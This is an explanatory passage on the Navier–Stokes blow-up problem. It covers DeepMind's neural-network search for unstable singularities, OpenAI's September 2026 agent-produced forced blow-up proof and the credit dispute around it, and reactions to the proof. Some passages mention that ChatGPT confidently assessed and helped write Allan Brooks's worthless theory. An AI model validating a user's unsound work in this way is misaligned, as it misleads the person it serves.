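Burgers' equation, which Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, is simple enough to work through by hand. It keeps little more than the troublesome term of Navier–Stokes, in one dimension:

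$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+u\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0.$$

Fast fluid catches up with slow fluid ahead of it, and the graph of velocity steepens until it is vertical. Suppose this happens at time 1, and try a solution of the form

$$u(x,t)=(1-t)^{\lambda}\,U(y),\qquad y=\frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+\lambda}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the rate of zooming. After substitution, every term contains the factor $(1-t)^{\lambda-1}$. Dividing by it leaves

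$$-\lambda U+\big((1+\lambda)y+U\big)\frac{dU}{dy}=0.$$

Time no longer appears, and the unknown is now a fixed profile $U$ with finite slope. The original flow still blows up, because its slope is the slope of $U$ divided by $1-t$. It is ten times as steep at time 0.9 as at the start, and a hundred times as steep at 0.99.

This equation has the solution $y=-U-U^{1+1/\lambda}$. Apart from a straight line, the profile is smooth everywhere only if the power $1+1/\lambda$ is 3, 5, 7 or another odd number, so $\lambda$ must be 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. The fluid equations in the DeepMind work also seem to have smooth profiles only at isolated values of $\lambda$, but nobody has a formula for those profiles, so the network has to find both the profile and its $\lambda$.

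### Stable and unstable singularities

A stable singularity still forms if the starting flow changes slightly, but an unstable one needs a perfectly tuned start. In Burgers' equation, $\lambda=1/2$ is stable and gives the profile $y=-U-U^3$, while $\lambda=1/4$ is unstable and gives $y=-U-U^5$. Suppose a small disturbance adds a little $U^3$ to the second profile. At $U=0.01$, $U^3$ is 10,000 times as large as $U^5$, so even a tiny cubic term dominates close enough to the singularity. The unstable profile therefore forms only if the flow has no cubic term at all.

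Ordinary simulations therefore find stable singularities. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a can, with the top half spinning one way and the bottom half the other. At the wall, where the two currents met, the vorticity (a measure of how fast the fluid spins around a point) grew beyond what their computer could handle. In 2022 Hou and Jiajie Chen proved that a singularity does form there. Hou and Luo could see it despite rounding errors, which would have ruined an unstable singularity. Buckmaster compared searching for an unstable one to balancing a pen on its tip while the wind blows. The rescaled equation has no time in it, so small errors can't grow over time as they do in a simulation.

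Mathematicians cared about unstable singularities because they expected the Navier–Stokes equations to have no stable ones in a fluid without walls. Charles Fefferman told Quanta that many people believed singularities existed but were unstable, "so we never see them".

Unstable singularities also offered a possible way for a blow-up to happen despite friction. In the families that Wang and colleagues studied, the more unstable profiles have smaller values of $\lambda$, which gives them a better chance of surviving friction. When a time $s$ remains before the blow-up, friction can smooth out features narrower than about $\sqrt{s}$, ignoring constants, while the self-similar feature is about $s^{1+\lambda}$ wide. If $s$ is 0.0001, friction smooths out anything narrower than about 0.01. A feature with $\lambda=1$ is by then only 0.00000001 wide, so friction would have erased it long before.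 By this rough estimate, the feature stays wide enough to survive only if $1+\lambda$ is below 1/2.

### Training a network on an equation

The DeepMind team used physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs. Most neural networks learn from examples, such as labelled photographs. *Discovering new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics* (Wang and Blackwell, 2025) explains that a PINN trains on an equation instead. The network is a formula with thousands or tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, which takes a position $y$ and returns the value of the profile there. The researchers put its output into the rescaled equation at many sample points. An exact solution would give zero everywhere. The amount left over is called the residual, and training adjusts the numbers to make it smaller.

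Without further constraints, this procedure can produce nonsense. A profile that is zero everywhere has zero residual, so the researchers fixed the profile's value at one point to rule this out. The residual can also be tiny at the sample points but large between them, so they penalised the residual's rate of change too. They used coordinates that squeeze an infinite plane into a finite region, and built the expected symmetry and the decay at great distances into the formula. In early runs the profiles seemed to vanish unusually fast near the centre, so they built that in as well.

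Standard training methods were not accurate enough, so the team switched to a Gauss–Newton optimiser. This method uses far more information about how a network's adjustable numbers act together, and is practical only because the networks are so small. It brought the residual of one solution to about $10^{-8}$ in roughly three hours on a single graphics processor. For some solutions, the team then trained a second network to correct the error of the first. For the one-dimensional equation, this brought the residual to about $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

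To check a value of $\lambda$, the researchers held $\lambda$ fixed slightly above or below it and retrained. The residual rose on both sides, which is good evidence that they had found an isolated smooth solution rather than just forcing a flexible formula to fit.

### The candidates and their pattern

The one-dimensional equation is the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) model, which can be pictured as describing the boundary between two opposing currents. The incompressible porous media (IPM) equation describes fluid seeping through soil or rock. When the fluid is bounded by a wall, the Boussinesq equations behave almost exactly like the frictionless Euler equations in Hou and Luo's can.

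| Equation | Candidates | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| CCF | Stable and two unstable | $10^{-13}$ for the stable and first unstable, $10^{-7}$ for the second |
| IPM | Stable and three unstable | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Boussinesq | Stable and three unstable | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

Eight of these eleven were new, and seven of the eight were unstable. The team also had a fourth unstable candidate for Boussinesq, but could not yet say how accurate its $\lambda$ was. Quanta's count of four new candidates for the Euler equations includes it. Wang and Blackwell compare the largest errors to getting the Earth's diameter wrong by a few centimetres. This understates the errors of the least accurate candidates, since one part in ten million of the diameter is more than a metre.

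Within each family, the first unstable solution had one direction in which a nudge would knock it off course, the second had two, and so on. For IPM and Boussinesq, the values of $\lambda$ also followed a pattern. If $n$ is the number of unstable directions, then approximately

$$\lambda_n=\frac{1}{1.1459\,n+0.9723}\quad\text{(IPM)},\qquad \lambda_n=1+\frac{1}{1.4187\,n+1.0863}\quad\text{(Boussinesq)}.$$

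Burgers' equation has an exact rule of the same form, $\lambda_n=1/(2n+2)$, which follows from the algebra. The rules for the fluids are only curves fitted to a few points. In November 2025 some of the team tested the rule for IPM. In *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) found a fourth unstable solution with $\lambda$ close to 0.2, where the September formula predicts 0.18. With adjusted constants, a straight line still fitted all five values of $1/\lambda$ very well. So the rule was a decent guide to where to look next, but its constants were not reliable.

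The Boussinesq formula also shows how far this family was from Navier–Stokes. To overcome ordinary viscosity, $1+\lambda_n$ would have to be below 1/2, but $\lambda_n$ stays above 1 however large $n$ becomes, so $1+\lambda_n$ stays above 2. Diego Córdoba, one of the mathematicians the CCF model is named after, told Quanta that the new solutions "are unstable, but not that unstable".

### What was proved

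As of January 2026, nobody had proved that any of the new candidates was a real singularity. The residuals were small, but a small residual does not guarantee that an exact solution exists nearby. For example, $x=0$ leaves a residual of only $10^{-10}$ in $x^2+10^{-10}=0$, but the equation has no real solution. Near zero, the left side barely changes with $x$, so no small correction can remove the error.

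A computer-assisted proof must therefore show that the fluid equation responds properly to small corrections. It uses interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, so that rounding cannot hide a mistake. *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates* (2026), which builds on the proof for Hou and Luo's can, identifies showing this response as the fundamental difficulty. Constructing an accurate profile is easier. Nearly a decade passed between Hou and Luo's simulation and the proof for their can.

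The CCF model was closest to a proof. Wang and colleagues considered a residual of $10^{-13}$ small enough for one, and said that a proof for the first unstable solution was in preparation. It would show that singularities still form under a weak form of friction, up to a strength of about 0.62 on a scale where ordinary viscosity is 2. The second unstable solution suggested a limit of about 0.68. The November paper also reduced this solution's residual to $10^{-13}$ and changed its $\lambda$ from 0.4703 to 0.4713. But in October 2026 *Remarks on a multi-dimensional transport equation with nonlocal velocity* (2026) still listed blow-up at any strength from 0.5 up to 1 as an open problem.

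### The difference from a chatbot

PINNs and chatbots are both neural networks, and news reports call both AI, but Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* points out that they otherwise have little in common. A PINN returns a table of numbers, which is clearly not a proof. Its user cannot improve its score by arguing with it, because the score improves only when the residual shrinks. Allan Brooks had no such measure for his ideas, only the assessments generated by ChatGPT, which had also helped write them.

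Language models could already help with research mathematics in January 2026, particularly when something else checked their work. Gómez-Serrano was also part of a team using AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and a separate scoring function keeps the best versions. According to Brown University's *From the Lab* (2026), the team tried it on 67 problems, and it matched the best known solution to most of them and beat it on a few. Gómez-Serrano said the team's pace around the turn of the year was about one problem every other day. This method works when a computer can score each attempt, as in packing shapes more tightly. A computer can't score a written argument for one of the Clay statements in this way, so a person has to read it or translate it into Lean.

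So Moss could have received real mathematical help from AI. But the specialists had purpose-built networks and years of experience with these equations, and they claimed much less than she reportedly did. They called their results candidates, said which ones they had not validated, and named the next problem to solve, finding a singularity in the Euler equations without a wall. Even that result would have left out friction. Pedram Hassanzadeh, a fluid dynamicist at the University of Chicago who was not involved, said in Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* that an Euler singularity would be a big achievement but would not answer the question about Navier–Stokes. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that one might daydream about that problem "for a day or two" before running out of good enough ideas.

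### From February to August 2026

The planned route from Euler to Navier–Stokes soon looked less promising. The plan was to find a frictionless blow-up so violent that friction would be a minor correction, an approach that had already worked for compressible fluids such as air. In February, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved limits on the zoom rate in a fluid without walls (*On putative self-similarity for incompressible 3D Euler*, 2026). If the flow has finite energy, $1+\lambda$ must be at least 2/5. If the profile is also symmetric about an axis and its velocity can be differentiated twice, $1+\lambda$ must be at least 1/2, and friction is then no longer a minor correction.

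The DeepMind searches relied on this symmetry to make the computation manageable. Without it, the range from 2/5 to 1/2 stayed open. Constantin and colleagues closed that range too, but only for smooth profiles in which all the fluid away from the centre eventually moves outwards in the rescaled picture. Vlad Vicol told Scientific American that with axial symmetry the approach "would really require a miracle". He still thought the DeepMind team might find an Euler singularity without a wall.

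People working without such networks also made progress. In March Steve Shkoller, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, posted a proof, more than 100 pages long, that the Euler equations can blow up without a wall. The flow in his paper, *Incompressible Euler Blowup at the $C^{1,\frac{1}{3}}$ Threshold* (2026), is not self-similar and starts from a velocity less smooth than the Clay problem requires. *Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler with $C^{1,1/3-}$ Velocity I* (2026) describes a similar result that another group reached independently by a different method.

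On 26 August Brown University reported that Gómez-Serrano was still looking for a Navier–Stokes candidate, and that proving one could take years. Less than two weeks later OpenAI published its proof. On the same day Tao (2026) drew attention to a promising PINN candidate by Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar for Euler without a wall. It appeared to be stable, contrary to what most specialists had expected, but this was unproved. A proof of Euler blow-up from a smooth start, without a wall or an outside force, followed in November. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Buckmaster and two colleagues wrote it with heavy AI assistance.

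## The AI proof of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents had found a flow that starts at rest, obeys the three-dimensional equations under a smooth outside force, and whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. This proves statements C and D of the Clay description. OpenAI published a paper of about 165 pages and a version of the proof in Lean, software that checks proofs step by step.

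### The theorem

The theorem in OpenAI's paper covers every positive viscosity. For each one there is a smooth force, which acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and a smooth flow that satisfies both equations from time 0 until just before time 1. The fluid is at rest at the start, and all the motion stays inside a bounded region. The flow also satisfies

$$\sup_{0\le t<1}\int |u(x,t)|^2\,dx<\infty,\qquad \limsup_{t\to 1}\,\max_x|u(x,t)|=\infty.$$

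The condition on the left keeps the kinetic energy below a fixed limit. The one on the right means that the top speed becomes arbitrarily large as time approaches 1.

Statement C also requires that no other flow with the same start and the same force stays smooth for all time with bounded energy. Two such flows must be identical for as long as both are smooth, so a flow that stayed smooth forever would match OpenAI's flow until time 1. Its speed would then become unbounded, which contradicts its smoothness. Statement D concerns flows that repeat in space. The motion fits inside a box, so filling space with copies of the box gives such a flow.

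*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the theorem does not settle statements A and B, which concern flows without an outside force. A forced blow-up still counts, because Charles Fefferman's official text allows a smooth force in statements C and D. Many experts had pictured the problem without a force, however. Scientific American reported that the Clay problem "as written, is solved", but that some mathematicians might see the force as a loophole. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* left it to mathematicians to say whether a forced blow-up counts. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

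The force alone doesn't cause the breakdown, because a smooth force confined to a bounded region and a limited time has a maximum strength $F$ and can add at most $F$ to the speed of a parcel of fluid in one unit of time. Any further speed has to come from the fluid's own pressure and friction.

### How the flow breaks down

The flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. In its central part, fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves along it, upwards and downwards. A parcel of fluid circles faster as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in their arms. Without friction, a parcel that halved its distance from the axis would circle at twice the speed. Friction carries some of this spin back outwards, but the inflow keeps bringing more. Because the fluid is incompressible, it can keep flowing in only because it also flows out along the axis.

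If $\tau$ is the time left before the singularity, the size and speed of the vortex's core are, apart from constants,

$$\text{radius}\sim\tau^{1/2},\qquad \text{length}\sim\tau^{1/2-h},\qquad \text{speed}\sim\tau^{-1/2-h},$$

where $h$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Each time $\tau$ falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and the speed rises by a factor of between 100 and 110. The core's volume shrinks so quickly that its energy still falls, by a factor of between 76 and 100.

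The core of OpenAI's vortex keeps a radius of about $\sqrt{\tau}$, the width below which friction smooths features out. Friction therefore remains as important as the inflow until the end, and the construction has to balance the two. The planned route through Euler would have made friction a minor correction.

Multiplying the cube of the speed by the core's volume gives $\tau^{-4h}$, so for any positive $h$ the integral of $|u|^3$ over the core grows without limit, though very slowly when $h$ is small. With $h=0$, the integral would stay bounded, and Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák used such a bound to prove smoothness for unforced flows. The stretching is also slow. Even if $h$ were 1/100, the core would become twice as slender only when $\tau$ had fallen by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

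This core has to join calmer fluid further out, and the equations do not balance in the ring between them. The imbalance could be treated as an outside force, as with any velocity field, but that force would become infinite at time 1. OpenAI's construction therefore adds ripples in the ring that carry momentum to where it is missing.

A ripple can carry spin outwards even though its velocity averages to zero. Suppose the fluid moving outwards at 1 unit of speed also circles the axis 1 unit faster than its surroundings, and the fluid moving inwards at 1 unit circles 1 unit slower. The outward speed and the extra circling speed both average zero, but their product is $1\times1$ for the outward flow and $(-1)\times(-1)$ for the inward flow, which is 1 in both cases. Both movements shift spin outwards, because faster fluid moves out and slower fluid moves in.

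A tiny outside force starts each ripple, which then grows by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of the vortex. That difference also winds the ripple into an ever finer pattern, until friction outweighs the growth and the ripple dies away. New ripples follow on ever smaller scales as time approaches 1. The ripples cancel the worst of the imbalance, and a long series of corrections removes whatever else would become infinite, leaving the smooth force in the theorem.

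### Ten thousand agents

The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had been training since 28 August. OpenAI described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set the model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents received statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

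OpenAI also gave the agents easier questions, including whether the frictionless Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours. (Tristan Buckmaster and two colleagues also proved this version in November.) OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. It used Codex, its coding assistant, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. People therefore chose the problem and steered the search, but the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

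The successful group of about 10,000 agents, all working at once, found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much text as ChatGPT wrote to Allan Brooks. GPT-6 Astra then needed 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, put the computing cost at several million dollars. At a news conference covered in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the company said a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort.

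The agents produced about 170 billion more tokens on the other problems, but OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem that day.

### The dispute over credit and data

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released three related proofs that the Euler equations and two simpler fluid equations can blow up under a smooth force. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, and had checked the Euler proof in Lean by 22 August.

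Both teams drew heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. Since Martínez-Zoroa's doctoral dissertation of 2021, the pair had been constructing singularities without computers. They add up infinitely many smooth layers of flow so that the total blows up. But the forces add up too, and the total force may be rough even if each layer's force is smooth. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), the force in one of their Euler constructions was guaranteed to have only one derivative, whereas the Clay problem requires infinitely many. With Fan Zheng, they had also extended the method to fluids with a weak form of friction, but they still lacked a smooth force and full friction.

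OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company's approach and Buckmaster and Alpöge's "appear to be different", as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported. Buckmaster disputes this. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* said the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called its strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. Both views are partly right. OpenAI's proof starts from a single self-similar vortex rather than a stack of layers, but in both constructions larger motions amplify finer ripples, and corrections keep the leftover force under control.

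The timing made Buckmaster suspicious. Hardly anyone else was working with smooth forces, and OpenAI began its effort on the day it heard a rumour that it later realised was about him and Alpöge. He had also been putting drafts of their work into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone, but he called for an independent investigation.

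OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. Bubeck said that the company had not used their prompts or proofs to prompt its models. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that its models learned in training from records, with identifying details removed, of the pair's work with its products, but does not rule it out.

The choice of a smooth force is weak evidence that it had. Statement C mentions a smooth force, and OpenAI says it gave some agents statements C and D to work on. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found the published papers from Madrid. The rumour may still have mattered a great deal, since by OpenAI's account it prompted the whole effort.

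Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pressed for Alpöge's removal as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Terence Tao worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour could set off a huge AI effort. The European Mathematical Society celebrated the result but objected that outsiders could not use the model behind it.

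### The Clay Institute's position

Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled". It added that the process for evaluating solutions and assigning credit was "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, which nobody had received at the start of December.

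The Clay Mathematics Institute issued its latest statement on 4 December, after Alpöge announced another AI proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November. That proof was also checked in Lean. The institute held to its rules. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) summarises its position as requiring human understanding as well as a formal check. The same rules apply to Navier–Stokes, and because they require a two-year wait, the institute could not award that prize before late 2028 even if someone claimed it.

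Mathematicians have already begun trying to understand the proof. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) called OpenAI's result a major advance and rewrote the part about the vortex more readably, with a new and simpler model of the inner core. In November they did the same for the ripples in a second paper. They claim no original mathematical contribution in either paper, but both are useful because other people can follow the argument in them.

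### Russian reactions and the Lean check

Russian media differed in how readily they accepted the claim. The television channel Пятый канал (Channel Five) told viewers that AI had solved the riddle of the millennium. Antipov (2026) wrote in *ИИ замахнулся на нерешённую задачу века. OpenAI заявила о решении Навье-Стокса* ("AI takes a swing at the unsolved problem of the century. OpenAI announces a solution of Navier–Stokes") that mathematicians now had to examine the result independently.

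Scientists who spoke to journalists disagreed about its importance. The mathematician Alexander Gasnikov ranked the problem third among the Millennium problems, behind P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis, according to Южный федеральный's *ИИ против уравнений XIX века* (2026) ("AI against nineteenth-century equations"). Zolotykh, a scientist at Nizhny Novgorod State University, told RIA Novosti that the solution would not greatly affect science. But RT quoted Shamil Pozdnyakov, who heads an institute that studies inland waters, as saying that a reliable solution of the equations would help to forecast the movement of water and sediment. A better way to calculate flows would do that, but OpenAI's theorem doesn't provide one. It doesn't invalidate existing calculations either, and Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, reassured readers that planes would not fall out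 of the sky.

A month later Anton Frolov, a senior vice-president at the Russian bank Sberbank, told the news service Vesti that other mathematicians had done a substantial part of the work and that OpenAI's system had only covered "the last mile". He is right that the proof relied on earlier work, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed to complete the final part themselves. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock".

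On 9 September, the day after the announcement, Sergei Yershov of the Lavrentyev Institute of Hydrodynamics dismissed what neural networks offer as "просто шляпа", roughly "just rubbish". He said that their solutions to difficult theorems may turn out to be false, and that AI can produce proofs that no research team in the world could understand.

Anyone can use Lean to check whether the proof is valid, so nobody has to trust OpenAI or its model. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean code is the one in Fefferman's text, with a smooth force, bounded energy and the right equations.

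Yershov's worry about unreadable proofs is better founded, because Lean can accept an argument that hardly anyone understands. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and described the Euler paper they released as "AI slop". Yet that proof passed the check. A reader judging by style would have preferred the text ChatGPT gave Brooks, which was tidy and confident for page after page but described a worthless theory.

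Strong AI systems still make ordinary mistakes. In October 2026, a day after releasing its 722 mathematics papers, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. A wrong sign can ruin a proof. For example, if someone reversed the sign of the friction term in the Navier–Stokes equations, friction would sharpen differences in velocity instead of smoothing them, and a "proof" of blow-up would be easy but worthless. Three of 722 is a small share, but it includes only the errors found within a day.

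People made such mistakes long before AI did. In *Какие ваши доказательства* ("What is your proof?"), Khrulkov and Fanaskov (2026) reminded Russian readers of two earlier attempts at the Navier–Stokes problem. Penelope Smith of Lehigh University in Pennsylvania withdrew her 2006 paper within about a month, after finding the error herself. Mukhtarbay Otelbaev, a scientist from Kazakhstan, published a proof in 2014, and colleagues found an error within weeks. Both had shown their arguments to other mathematicians, so there was something specific to correct.

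### Why the proof does not support the January claim

OpenAI's proof supports only its own conclusion, and it can't repair or confirm Eva Moss's separate argument, which nobody has seen. Someone who remembered Baza's item might still have seen the September headlines about a neural network solving the Navier–Stokes problem and wondered whether she had been right all along.

Even a correct answer would earn her no credit by itself. The question is whether solutions always stay smooth or can break down, so a guess has a fair chance of being right. OpenAI set agents to work on both possibilities, and those working on breakdown had achieved nothing until they had a proof. A bad argument can also reach a true conclusion. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong.

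It is also unclear whether Moss's answer was right. If she claimed that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, OpenAI's theorem neither confirms nor refutes her claim, because the flow in that theorem needs a force. If she claimed a breakdown under a smooth force, her conclusion was true, but her proof could still be invalid. If she found a formula for a particular flow, she was not addressing the Clay problem.

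The September result is also little evidence of what a member of the public could have got from a chatbot in January. OpenAI needed thousands of agents, several million dollars and a model whose training had begun only on 28 August. This makes it less likely that an ordinary chatbot had produced a valid proof eight months earlier, but it doesn't show that Moss's proofs were wrong. If a manuscript from January 2026 appeared, mathematicians could read it, and a model such as GPT-6 Astra could try to translate it into Lean. A complete and correct proof of C from that month would predate OpenAI's, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

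Moss reportedly also solved the "mysteries of black holes". Anthropic published results on black holes in November 2026, but they can't confirm her claim either, because Baza's phrase is too vague to compare with them.
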